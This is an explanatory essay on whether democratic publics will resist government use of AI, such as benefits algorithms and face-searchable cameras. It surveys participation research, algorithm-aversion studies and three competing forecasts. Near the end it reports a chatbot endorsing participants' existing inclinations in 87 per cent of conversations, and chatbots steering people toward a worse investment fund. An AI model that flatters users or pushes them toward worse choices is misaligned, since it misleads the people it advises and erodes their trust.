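# Will democratic publics check AI-enabled state power? The evidence on trust in algorithms, automated government and surveillance

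## What it would take for a public to check state power

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a broad term for computer systems that do things people associate with human intelligence, such as understanding language, learning from data and supporting decisions. Governments have adopted it quickly. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports thousands of government AI projects in its member countries, most of them wealthy democracies. It also draws on a review of 200 government uses of AI, which were most common in public services, civic participation, the administration of justice, and policing and disaster response.

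AI-enabled state power means what a government can do to or about its citizens because of AI. Suppose a woman applies for housing benefit. Software compares her form with her tax records, scores the claim as suspicious and stops the payment before a caseworker reads it. In a city with two thousand street cameras, officers used to watch hours of recordings to find one person. With face-recognition software, one officer can enter a photograph and get a list of places and times where the person was recorded. A roadside camera system photographs a speeding car, reads the number plate, looks up the owner and issues a fine without a police officer. The benefits claim and the speeding fine are also examples of automated decision-making, the use of software to make or substantially shape decisions about people.

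Each of these tools has ordinary uses that most people would welcome. The worry is that they could concentrate power, giving a few people control over important decisions with little effective oversight. This is partly because they reduce the need for staff. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that large undertakings have always needed large workforces, whose leaders had to convince them that the project was at least acceptable. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak. The profile is mainly about AI far more powerful than a benefits checker, but the point also holds on a small scale, because an agency with fewer officials has fewer people who might refuse an order, leak a document or resign. Courts, legislatures and the public then have to do more to restrain the state.

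### The four steps of a public check

For a public to check a use of power, people have to notice it, object to it, act on the objection and succeed. In the case of the cameras, residents learn that the police can now search the footage by face, and enough of them object. Some of those who object sue, march or vote over it, and the city switches off the search function or puts it under a judge's control.

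Legal sociologists have long used a similar scheme for private grievances. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (1981) divides the path from an injury to a legal dispute into naming (a person perceives that something harmful has happened), blaming (the harm becomes a grievance against someone) and claiming (the grievance becomes a dispute). By its account, only a tiny fraction of the events that could lead to a lawsuit or an informal dispute do so. Forecasts about AI and the state differ mostly over where the sequence will stop. The resistance view is that publics will get through all four steps often enough to matter. The acquiescence view is that most people will not object. The lost-leverage view is that objections will lose their force once AI lets rulers do without people's labour, taxes and obedience.

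It can be hard for people to notice that the state is using AI. A letter refusing a benefit may not mention the software used to make the decision, and a camera looks the same whether or not a computer can search its footage. When the OECD asked people how confident they were about their government's future use of AI, up to a quarter gave a neutral answer or said they did not know. People who do notice won't necessarily object, and some residents who hear about the face search will be relieved that the police have it.

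The largest drop in numbers that researchers have measured is between people who object and people who act. *Micromobilization*, a textbook chapter on how people join social movements, describes a 1980s survey by the sociologists Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema. In it, 74 per cent of respondents opposed the deployment of cruise missiles in the Netherlands, but 4 per cent went to a large demonstration against it. To take part, a sympathiser had to have some contact with the peace movement, believe the march would do some good, know other people who were going, and be free of obstacles such as illness or work.

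Some people who intend to sign a petition never do, even though signing takes only a minute. The chapter also describes a later study of a Dutch petition against the same missiles, in which 18.2 per cent of those who had meant to sign changed their minds within months, and 14.8 per cent of the rest never signed. So about 70 of every 100 people who had meant to sign did.

If a campaign gets the face search switched off, everyone in the city benefits, so each person has a reason to leave the effort to others. This free-rider problem is one explanation for inaction, but free riding in the strict sense accounted for little of it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Only 13 per cent of the local residents who shared the goals of a new protest group took part in its activities. When researchers asked the other 87 per cent why they had not, the most common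 answer (26 per cent) was that they had not known the group existed, and just 5 per cent said that others could do the job. Klandermans (2015), in *Collective Action*, adds that expectations are self-fulfilling, because people who think few others will turn up stay away themselves. As a guide to normal levels of participation, the same article reports surveys of 16 European countries between 2002 and 2010, in which about 25 per cent of people said they had signed a petition in the past year, 17 per cent had boycotted a product and 6 or 7 per cent had joined a lawful demonstration.

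Citizens of a democracy can act in several ways, each with its own weakness. They can vote out the officials responsible, but an election makes them judge surveillance cameras together with taxes, schools and every other issue. They can vote on a single measure in a referendum, where the law provides for one. They can protest to press officials between elections. They can strike, which works only if someone needs their labour. A lawsuit requires a single person with a valid claim and the means to pursue it, and a judge can halt a programme that most voters like. People can also refuse to cooperate, as when residents withhold their data, caseworkers override the software's score or engineers decline to build the next version.

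None of this guarantees success. A government can wait out a large march, or drop a programme and revive it under another name. But a check does not always need mass participation. One journalist may notice a problem and a handful of lawyers may act on it, while most people only mildly disapprove. Opinion polls can therefore overestimate or underestimate the public's ability to check the state.

### Trusting an algorithm and consenting to its use

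Much of the research on whether people object to algorithms comes from psychology and marketing, and it concerns algorithms in general. Algorithm aversion means preferring human judgment to an algorithm's, even when the algorithm performs at least as well. Algorithm appreciation means giving advice or a decision more weight when one believes it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. These attitudes vary with the context, as *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) notes, so they are less contradictory than they look.

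Trusting an algorithm's advice is different from consenting to a government's use of one. A driver using a navigation app can ignore its advice, and soon finds out whether the route was good. Someone whose housing benefit has been stopped by an algorithm can't ignore the decision or quickly find out whether it was a good one. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025), a set of experiments on financial and romantic choices, describes algorithmic decision-making as a trade in which a person gives up control over a decision for a better outcome. When a government automates a decision, the agency makes that trade on the claimant's behalf.

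*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) treats government use of AI as a problem of delegation and separates three questions: whether anyone can understand how the system reached its decision, whether the government could go back to doing the work without it once the experienced caseworkers have left, and whether the person concerned can challenge the result. Knowing that a system is accurate doesn't settle any of these questions. Someone may oppose face recognition precisely because they believe it identifies people better than any police officer, while someone else may accept benefits software they consider mediocre because the old office took six months to reply.

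Whether people prefer a human to AI also depends on whether the case is their own. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies), which found that people who must act on advice prefer it from a human, while onlookers rate AI and human advice alike. Most people who answer a survey about welfare software are onlookers.

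### Kinds of evidence

Laboratory studies observe actual choices. A participant might make a forecast, see an algorithm's forecast and decide which to use, with a small payment for accuracy. Because the researcher controls the conditions, the cause of any difference in choices is fairly clear. But the stakes are low, and nobody exercises authority over anybody else.

In a vignette experiment, survey respondents are randomly assigned to read different versions of a short scenario and then answer the same questions. Wuttke and colleagues ran one in Britain on tax administration, welfare benefits and bail decisions. Some respondents read about a service run by people and others about one that used AI, and some versions drew attention to a particular risk, such as the difficulty of challenging a decision. Because assignment is random, differences between the groups' answers come from differences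 in the text. The experiment doesn't show whether people would come across the same information outside the survey.

In a conjoint experiment, people judge or choose between options whose features vary at random. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) describes the usual forced-choice form, in which each respondent sees two or more profiles, each a list of attributes, and picks one. The profiles could be camera systems that differ in who may search the footage, how long the police keep it and whether they need a court order. If respondents pick systems with a court order 60 per cent of the time and systems without one 40 per cent of the time, requiring a court order makes a system 20 percentage points more likely to be picked. The method is good at showing which safeguards affect people's choices. The forced-choice form cannot show whether people want cameras at all, because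 respondents have to pick one of the systems.

Polls that repeat the same question over the years can show whether opinion is moving, but seldom why. The answers also depend heavily on wording. The OECD asked people how confident they were, on a scale from 0 to 10, that government agencies "will achieve" outcomes such as lower costs or fair treatment, and counted answers of 6 or more as confident. The question was about how agencies could use AI in the future, so respondents were predicting what government would do, not judging a system they had encountered.

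Researchers often study the effect of a terrorist attack using a survey that happened to be under way when it occurred, comparing people interviewed just before the attack with people interviewed just after. *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design*, by Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández, sets out the conditions for this to work, using the January 2015 attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo in Paris as an example. Nothing else that affects the answers may change at the same time. The 2016 attack in Nice fell on Bastille Day, so a surge of national feeling afterwards could have come from the attack or the holiday. The date of a person's interview must also be unrelated to that person's opinions, which fails when interviewers finish one region before starting the next. Even when these conditions hold, the comparison picks up the effect of politicians' speeches and news coverage after the attack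 as well as that of the attack itself.

Bertoli, Jakli and Pascoe (2026), in *Analyzing the impact of events through surveys*, put the possible errors into a formula. In words:

change in answers = effect of the event + different people answering + other changes over time + anticipation of the event + change in misreporting

Suppose support for phone surveillance is 50 per cent before an attack and 62 per cent after it, but the later interviews took place in a region where support was already 4 points higher. The attack then accounts for 8 points at most, and for fewer if it also made people more reluctant to admit their doubts. It may well have done so, since Bertoli and colleagues cite research finding that threatening, violent events make survey respondents more inclined to give socially approved answers. Interviewing the same people twice removes the regional problem, but some will repeat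 what they said the first time.

Real votes have consequences, unlike survey answers, but they are rare. A single referendum result does not show which feature of a proposal decided the outcome, and it reflects only the views of those who voted.

### Reading an effect size

Studies use different scales, so researchers convert their results into a common unit such as Cohen's d. This is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual answers (the standard deviation). Suppose one group reads that a caseworker refused a benefit claim and gives the decision an average fairness rating of 6.0 out of 10. A second group reads that software refused it and gives an average of 5.6. If the standard deviation in both groups is 2, then d = (5.6 − 6.0) / 2 = −0.2.

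By convention, a d of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With a d of −0.2, the two groups' ratings overlap almost entirely. A randomly chosen person who read about software will give a lower rating than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, calculated a similar average, −0.21, for consumers' reactions to AI.

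A small d can still matter politically. If exactly half of the first group would vote to keep the system, a drop of 0.2 means that only about 42 per cent of the second group would. But d measures only the distance between groups. In the example, both groups rated the decision on the fair side of the scale, so people can be measurably averse to software and still generally accept it.

### From stated attitudes to costly action

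The standing objection to all survey experiments is that people may not act as they say they would. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, tested this by comparing survey answers with real votes. Until 2003 some Swiss municipalities held referendums on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant and cast a secret ballot. In 2014 the researchers showed invented applicants with the same attributes to 1,979 Swiss citizens from those municipalities. In the real votes, people had rejected applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia about 15 to 19 percentage points more often than similar applicants from the Netherlands. The best survey design, a conjoint that showed two applicants side by side, estimated the effects of applicants' attributes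 to within 2 percentage points, on average, of their effects in the real votes.

This is strong support for using surveys to predict how people would vote in a referendum on a clearly described proposal, but much weaker support for using them to predict anything else. Voting by secret ballot takes almost no effort or risk, and voters didn't have to notice the issue themselves because they had been sent a leaflet about it.

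What people say they would do is a less reliable guide to what they actually do when the action is burdensome. Whiting and Ma (2020), in *Validating Vignette Designs with Real-world Data*, surveyed 1,897 rural residents in three Chinese provinces about land disputes. They compared what people said they would do in a hypothetical dispute with what people had done in real ones. The hypothetical answers overstated how many would take legal action, especially burdensome steps such as petitioning the government and going to court. The hypothetical and real responses also differed on whether political connections and legal knowledge affected who took such action. Petitioning officials in China carries risks that it does not carry in a democracy, so the gap may well be narrower elsewhere, but lawsuits are slow and expensive everywhere.

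Experiments that set out to change people's intentions also show a gap between intention and behaviour. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006) pooled 47 of them and found that interventions that shifted intentions by a d of 0.66 shifted behaviour by only 0.36. Much of the research on this gap concerns habits such as exercise, which benefit the person who makes the effort. Campaigning against a camera network takes a similar effort, but the benefit is shared with people who didn't take part.

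## Three views on whether publics will check AI-enabled state power

### Resistance

The resistance view starts from cases in which people found out about an algorithm, objected loudly and saw those responsible back down. In 2020 Britain's education department dropped an algorithm that had graded students whose exams were cancelled. Police in New Orleans gave up software that predicted where crimes would happen. A sister company of Google abandoned its plan for a district full of sensors in Toronto after three years of opposition from residents, academics and journalists. The Dutch government resigned in 2021 over a scandal in which a biased fraud-detection algorithm led officials to wrongly accuse thousands of families of cheating on child benefits.

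*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) lists 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled, some before they were ever used. Criticism or protest by civil society groups contributed to 26 of these decisions, critical reporting to 24, legal action to 19, and officials' doubts about whether the system worked to 31. Often several of these causes contributed to the same decision, so nobody can say how many of the 61 systems would have been paused or cancelled without public pressure.

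The list also can't show how often opposition succeeds, because it leaves out the systems that governments kept. The researchers found their cases by asking experts and searching news reports and official documents, which probably favours systems that people had complained about. The list does show that organised parts of the public have completed all four steps in several countries.

The resistance view also draws on research into how people form opinions about AI. People dislike losing control. In the British experiment by Wuttke and colleagues, even respondents who read only about the benefits of AI in government felt they had less control over its decisions than respondents who read about human officials. People also revise their opinions. American online workers who read experts' comments on AI's benefits or risks shifted their views of its use in public policy towards what they had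 read, and favourable comments won over some initial sceptics. If that is typical, democratic oversight could be meaningful, because citizens would turn against a risk-scoring tool they learned was biased and come round to one with a good record. But agencies can use publicity to exploit the same openness, and in this case the favourable comments moved opinion more than the unfavourable ones did.

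Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, presents a broader version of the argument, which she doubts, in her 80,000 Hours profile on extreme power concentration. One objection she lists to her own position is that power might stay distributed by default. In a democracy, the electorate, civil society and the media already hold power, and most of them would lose if it became concentrated. They will therefore try very hard to keep it, "if they are able to tell what's going on". Ordinary regulation might then be enough to share the gains from automation and prevent the worst misuse.

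The condition in that sentence means that resistance depends on whether people notice automated systems. This is hard to meet, since Redden and colleagues found that in most cases governments do not tell the public where and how they use them. Many of those who expect publics to resist therefore want governments to keep public registers of the algorithms they use.

### Acquiescence

Someone who expects publics to go along can accept all of this and reply that the best-known retreats involved systems that had visibly failed, so they don't show whether publics would also resist a system that works.

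According to procedural justice theory, people will accept even a decision they dislike if the process was fair, so they ought to care a good deal about whether an algorithm is open to inspection. Other work on democratic government suggests that people care mainly about what the state delivers. König, Felfeli and colleagues (2022) tested both expectations in *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement* by having Germans choose between versions of an algorithm for predicting burglaries or skin cancer. Respondents liked transparency and giving the people affected a say in the design, but they would give up either one for a small gain in effectiveness.

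König and colleagues conclude that citizens "seem unlikely to demand accountable algorithms", even in policing and health care, and that they "will hardly present a strong counterweight" to officials who think mostly about performance. Their respondents also lacked a firm standard for what counts as effective, which gives politicians room to present a mediocre system as a good one. The researchers argue that strong rules requiring accountability are more important if the public won't insist on it.

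They also name two situations in which the conclusion may not hold. People harmed by an algorithm may care much more about procedure than survey respondents choosing between hypothetical systems do. For the highest levels of political decision-making, earlier research suggests that people want either strong accountability or no algorithm at all. The conclusion is therefore strongest for routine administration, which is where governments have been automating.

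Fear may make people even more compliant. *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) surveyed people in 15 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic and found that greater worry about health made them more willing to sacrifice civil liberties. The historian Yuval Noah Harari had predicted something similar in his Financial Times essay *the world after coronavirus* (2020). He wrote that people who have to choose between privacy and health "will usually choose health" (quoted in The Business Standard's *Crafting a way out*). He added that temporary measures tend to outlast the emergency. Israel, for example, declared a state of emergency during its 1948 war of independence, never declared it over, and still uses many of the measures it adopted then.

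Harari thought people should not have to make this choice. The surveys also give a reason not to treat "the public" as a single group. In every country Alsan and colleagues studied, people disadvantaged by income, education or race were less willing to give up rights than better-off people. So were people who had lived under communist regimes.

The last part of the acquiescence case is that people get used to what works. Wuttke and colleagues develop this into an argument they call "failure by success". AI first makes a public service faster and cheaper. Citizens approve, and the government extends AI to more services. As it spreads, people begin to see that they cannot understand how it reaches decisions, cannot easily challenge them and can no longer do without it, and their trust in government falls.

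This sequence begins with acquiescence and is predicted to end in backlash. By then, experienced caseworkers may have left, and reversing automation would be expensive and slow. The evidence for the backlash is indirect. Wuttke and colleagues told people about the risks and recorded their reactions, and trust fell sharply. That shows how people respond to a paragraph about dependency on AI, but not whether they would respond the same way after twenty years of using automated services.

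### Lost leverage

Hadshar thinks public opposition may stop mattering. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in December 2025, she said she expects AI eventually to do most or all human work. She said this will "massively reduce the leverage of the average human person", who for now can always withhold labour.

She doesn't expect the United States to abolish the vote. In the future she describes, small groups within the parties still choose the candidates, but they rely on AI systems biased in favour of the large technology companies that run them. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete to offer the most generous state handouts, and voters, who are getting richer, are happy with that. A handful of oligarchs settle foreign policy and decide what the country invests in. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed her, sums up the worry as whether elections will "continue to matter at all".

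Hadshar also considers a cruder possibility. A government that cancelled an election today would face strikes, unrest and economic damage, but with an automated economy and army it might face none of these. "Maybe people would be upset, but why would that matter?" she asks. She thinks this scenario would take quite specific circumstances, and it isn't the outcome she mainly has in mind.

Qureshi objected that almost nobody wants power to become so concentrated, so the majority should win. Hadshar gave several reasons it might not. Change might come too fast for institutions that evolved to work at human speed. Powerful people might hide what they were doing, and the AI systems everyone else relied on for information might be biased. War, unemployment or a dispute over rights for AI might distract the public. Some people might accept the money. She agreed that if the danger were easy to see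 and nothing else seemed more pressing, people would "fight tooth and nail".

Several of these answers concern people who don't notice or don't object, so Hadshar's forecast overlaps with the acquiescence view, and the contented voters in her American scenario fit that view too. Only the lost-leverage view claims that a large majority could notice, object and act, and still lose. Hadshar ties this claim to AI much more capable than the systems of 2025, and says that if progress had stopped there she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration of power. A campaign that defeats a benefits algorithm today is therefore weak evidence against her claim.

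*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) is more sceptical, and denies that the public had much leverage to lose. It argues that democratic states have always coexisted with great inequalities of wealth and influence, and that failing to hold economic power to account is how they normally work. It calls it "simply delusional" to expect such institutions to restrain the power now building up around AI. The paper is mainly about technology companies. Its argument looks overstated when applied to government agencies, which have withdrawn dozens of systems, many of them partly in response to public criticism. It is stronger where an agency depends on a company that voters can't remove.

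### What each view predicts

Suppose the police in the city with two thousand cameras start using facial recognition to search the footage. Someone who holds the resistance view would expect opposition to grow once residents learn of the searches from a newspaper, and the council to limit them as a result. Among cities with the same software, they would expect tighter limits in those that disclose its use than in those that don't.

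On the acquiescence view, the news report alone changes little, because the outcome depends on whether residents object. If the police can show that the searches helped them catch a murderer, most residents will approve. A wrongful arrest may cause an outcry, but it will fade once the software makes fewer mistakes. On this view, the cities that restrict face search are likely to be the ones where it performed badly, regardless of what they disclosed.

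A third outcome, possible under the lost-leverage view, is that widespread opposition fails. Most residents could object, tens of thousands could march, and a new council could take office promising to end the searches, yet the searches would go on. People who expect acquiescence doubt that opposition would ever grow so large, while people who expect resistance doubt that a government could ignore it for long. If the lost-leverage view is right, the same amount of opposition should also achieve less over time, as the state comes to need fewer people.

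Real events are usually harder to sort among these views. When an agency withdraws a system, campaigners will credit public pressure, while a sceptic will point to officials who had already decided that it didn't work. Silence is just as ambiguous, because residents who say nothing about the cameras may be content, may never have heard of the searches, or may have given up. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes the last possibility, in which citizens "retreat into resignation or fragmented acts of resistance". When a poll finds little opposition, researchers can't distinguish between these explanations unless they also ask what people know and whether they think complaining would help.

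### The questions in dispute

The three views disagree first about how readily people defer to algorithms. If people generally trust software more than officials, few will object when an agency automates, but if they distrust software even where it does better, showing them that it is accurate will not end their opposition. Whether people accept automated government is a separate question, because someone who takes an algorithm's advice may still object to being governed by one, and the answer may differ between a tax office and a court.

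Harm from an automated decision becomes a political problem if the people affected blame the minister, but if the minister can pass the blame to the software or its supplier, their anger may never reach anyone with the power to change the system. The acquiescence view also holds only if most bystanders stay indifferent when the harm falls on somebody else, as they did for years in some benefits scandals.

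The resistance view relies on disclosure, so it depends most on whether information changes opinion. Holders of the acquiescence view can accept that people learn and still doubt that they will learn anything alarming, since governments and companies will supply much of the information. Nearly everyone agrees that frightened people accept more surveillance in a crisis. They disagree about whether people withdraw their consent when the danger passes, and whether the government then gives up any of its surveillance powers.

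A public that opposes a government's use of AI still has to act on that opposition and find someone who will respond. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares official consultations on AI in the United States, Colombia and Australia, and its subtitle states that policymakers "are not really listening" to citizens' concerns. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* adds that administrators under pressure tend to treat criticism as a challenge to their authority. It points instead to organised movements like the one against SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud that ran from 2014 to 2020. Organising can take years. When the United States rewrote the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys, patients and donor families had to work their way into a debate dominated by doctors and scientists, and the participants took ten years to reach a compromise that most of them could accept. Hadshar suspects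 that narrower groups such as journalists and judges are a more important check than the public as a whole, in which case polls of the general public do not measure the opinions that matter most.

Party loyalty could make all of these forecasts wrong. American Democrats and Republicans have so far differed little over the use of AI in public policy, but the same was once true of other technical subjects that later divided them. König and colleagues cite research finding that citizens readily give up democratic accountability when doing so advances policies they like. If that extends to AI, voters may support or oppose a surveillance system depending on which party holds the presidency.

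The last dispute is over how much leverage people will keep, and for how long. Hadshar allows that because manual work is hard to automate, human labour might rise in value before it falls, and that people could use those years to strengthen their institutions. The resistance view depends on that period being long, or on the institutions holding up without it.

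## Whether people prefer algorithmic or human judgment

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared statistical formulas with human forecasters on subjects such as academic results and parole violations, and found that the formulas did better. A review of 136 studies in 2000 also found that formulas did better, by about 10 per cent on average. Clinical psychologists were hostile to Meehl's work, and it became widely accepted that people distrust algorithms, though nobody tested this for decades. The two best-known sets of experiments, published in 2015 and 2019, seem at first to contradict each other.

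### Losing faith after an error

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) asked people to play a university admissions officer. They saw the application details of real business students, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how each had ranked among classmates. A statistical model built for the study used the same information. Before the main task, one group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate they were, a second saw how accurate the model's were, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual rank.

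Choosing the model was the better option for every group. Human forecasters made 15 to 29 per cent more error than the model in the admissions task, and 90 to 97 per cent more in a second task, ranking American states by their number of departing airline passengers. Yet in all four studies that varied what participants saw, which had 354 to 1,036 participants each, people who had watched the model forecast were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Participants who saw both sets of results were among the least likely to choose the model, although 83 per cent of them had seen it outperform the human forecasters.

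Seeing errors lowered people's confidence in the model more than their confidence in themselves. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 on a five-point scale in the control group and 2.49 among people who had seen only the model's results. Average confidence in one's own forecasts was 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 among people who had seen only their own results, a difference that could be due to chance. Inflated expectations may partly explain the larger drop for the model. In the largest study, the control group expected the model to place about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it placed 6. The control group also expected a human to place nearly 17 right, when the real figure was about 2, so disappointment alone can't explain why people were harder on the model.

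### Giving more weight to an algorithm's advice

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, measured how far people move towards advice when they are free to ignore it. A participant makes a guess, receives advice and gives a final answer. The measure is called weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final answer − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Suppose someone's first guess is 100, the advice is 140 and the final answer is 120. They moved 20 of the 40 points toward the advice, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely.

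In an experiment by Logg and colleagues, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph. They all received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below the true weight. Some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were accurate, because the algorithm only averaged those guesses. People gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people (d = 0.42). The results were similar when 215 people predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and when 286 people predicted whether one stranger would find another attractive (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers, recruited mostly through a professional society for the study of decision making, to predict the result of the attraction experiment.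 On average, the researchers expected people to give more weight to the advice from other people.

The participants in these experiments had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. In the 2015 studies, control groups that had seen no results also either preferred the model or were indifferent. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task with 403 people, who were given no information about past performance. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88 per cent tied their pay to the model, compared with 66 per cent when the alternative was their own estimate. Some apparent distrust of algorithms is therefore overconfidence in one's own judgment.

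The two findings are compatible because people tend to begin with a favourable view of an algorithm, at least for estimates and forecasts, and lose faith quickly when they see it err. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports three more forecasting studies with money at stake, which found that people will still use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

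### What the pooled studies show

By 2025 there were enough experiments for two large meta-analyses. Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, pooled 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They proposed that people consider whether AI is more capable than a human at making a decision and whether the decision calls for personal treatment. Where people saw AI as more capable and personal treatment as unnecessary, they preferred AI (d = 0.27). In all other cases they preferred humans (d = −0.50). MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives fraud detection and sorting large datasets as examples of tasks where people prefer AI, and therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis as examples where they prefer humans.

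Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela found an average effect of −0.21 across 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants. This average combines all kinds of use, so it hides much of the variation that Qin and colleagues were trying to explain.

To translate these figures, imagine drawing one person at random from those who judged an AI and one from those who judged a human. If answers in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, the chance that the first person gives the higher rating is

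chance = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For the −0.50 of Qin and colleagues the chance is about 36 per cent, and for the −0.21 of Zehnle and colleagues it is about 44 per cent. For the favourable 0.27 it is about 58 per cent. Even the strongest of these effects leaves a large minority on the other side.

The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* breaks down the unfavourable cases. With eight outlying results removed, the average was −0.43 where people thought AI capable but wanted personal treatment, −0.47 where they thought AI less capable but did not need personal treatment, and −0.36 where they thought AI less capable and wanted personal treatment. Either objection was enough to turn people against AI, and having both made no obvious difference. An agency that proves its software is accurate has still not addressed the desire for personal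 treatment.

Results from individual studies also vary widely around these averages. For the decisions where Qin and colleagues expect people to favour AI, they estimate that 80 per cent of new effects would fall between −0.14 and 0.67. A government that relied on the average could therefore be wrong about whether people would prefer a particular AI system to human judgment.

Some of the variation comes from study design. Appreciation was more pronounced when studies measured attitudes rather than behaviour, which suggests that people's stated views of AI are more favourable than their behaviour towards it. It was also more pronounced when each participant saw either a human or an AI than when the same participant saw both. The second difference matters in politics because a benefits claimant normally deals with either a human or an automated system, while a parliament debating automation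 compares the two. Direct comparison can still favour the algorithm. When Logg and colleagues let people choose between an algorithm and another participant as their adviser, 75 per cent chose the algorithm.

Zehnle and colleagues found that effects shrink as studies become more realistic. This need not conflict with the finding about behaviour, because whether a study measures behaviour is separate from whether its setting is realistic. Participants can make real choices in an artificial laboratory setting, or give their opinions of an app they have just used in a realistic one. The teams disagree about robots. Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for physical robots than for intangible algorithms, while Zehnle and colleagues found that robots drew the most negative reactions. The effect of a robot's body evidently depends on which studies a team includes. Both teams drew on roughly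 the same two decades of experiments, so their agreement on other points is not fully independent confirmation.

Differences between countries are harder to interpret. Qin and colleagues found more appreciation of AI where unemployment was low, which co-author Jackson Lu attributes to less fear of being replaced. Aversion was stronger in countries with high levels of education and internet use, which include many wealthy democracies, but a correlation across countries can't show that education makes people wary.

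People tend to like AI least in the areas where states use it. Responses were more negative for transport and public safety than for business and management, and Valenzuela, one of the three researchers, also lists law and social welfare among the most negative areas. The overall average of −0.21 therefore probably understates how reluctant people would be to accept AI in policing or welfare.

### Has aversion faded?

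Zehnle and colleagues found that responses to AI have become steadily less negative, and that aversion was close to zero in the most recent years they covered. The change was clearest in cognitive responses, such as judgments of how competent or useful AI is. According to Valenzuela, aversion began to fall faster in 2022, when tools such as ChatGPT first appeared.

A Swiss survey conducted before and after that boom suggests the opposite. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) reports that the share of answers calling a use of AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23.87 to 30.09 per cent. Average acceptance fell in five of the seven scenarios. Decisions about releasing prisoners, stopping a therapy and hiring were the least accepted both times, but outright rejection also increased for milder uses such as setting insurance premiums.

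These trends can both be real, because thinking that AI is competent is different from thinking that it should decide. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) separates aversion based on beliefs (the algorithm is worse at the job) from aversion based on preferences (choosing an algorithm is unpleasant in itself, however good it is). In its experiment, people judging answers to economic questions did not systematically favour those they believed a human had written. Belief-based aversion should fade as AI improves, which may explain the falling numbers in the meta-analysis, but better performance would not remove aversion based on preferences. The Swiss result covers only one country at two points in time, so it can't show whether objections on principle are growing elsewhere.

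The meta-analysis by Qin and colleagues provides little evidence about this period, because every article listed in its supplement appeared in 2022 or earlier. Participants in those studies judged statistical models, medical software and service robots. The best evidence on the systems people now talk to every day is from 2026.

### Chatbots in everyday use

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a real lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some first talked it over with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. The researchers told participants truthfully whether they would be talking to a chatbot or a person. People rated the chatbot as much more trustworthy than the human adviser (d = 0.92). By the formula above, someone advised by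 the chatbot would give a higher rating than someone advised by a person about 74 per cent of the time. Nothing in the older literature suggested so large a preference for AI.

It's less clear that participants preferred the chatbot because it was a machine. It wrote about 525 words per conversation, compared with 64 for the human advisers, and gave reasons for its recommendations far more often. It also endorsed what the participant was inclined to do in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for the humans. These differences may explain the preference, whereas in the photograph experiment the advice was identical and only the label changed.

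The higher trust had no detectable effect on how much people planned to donate. Planned donations averaged £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could be due to chance. One likely reason is that both kinds of adviser recommended about the same amount, roughly £36, when they named one.

A chatbot that pushes for a particular answer can change people's choices considerably. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, 2026) had people choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot promoting the better fund increased correct choices by over 20 percentage points, and one promoting the worse fund reduced them by almost 30. Paid human advisers had significantly less influence. The chatbot was just as effective when participants read that it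 belonged to a bank with an interest in the sale, which counts against the expectation that citizens will discount an AI adviser when they know whose interests it serves.

However, people still use their own judgment when these systems advise them. In a pension experiment in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), participants moved part of the way towards the AI's recommended portfolio and were selective about which parts to follow. The older preference for humans persists in health. Dolan (2026), in *People trust human nurses more than AI*, describes a study in which people found nurses' advice more credible than AI's, although whether the advice matched their intuitions often mattered more than who gave it.

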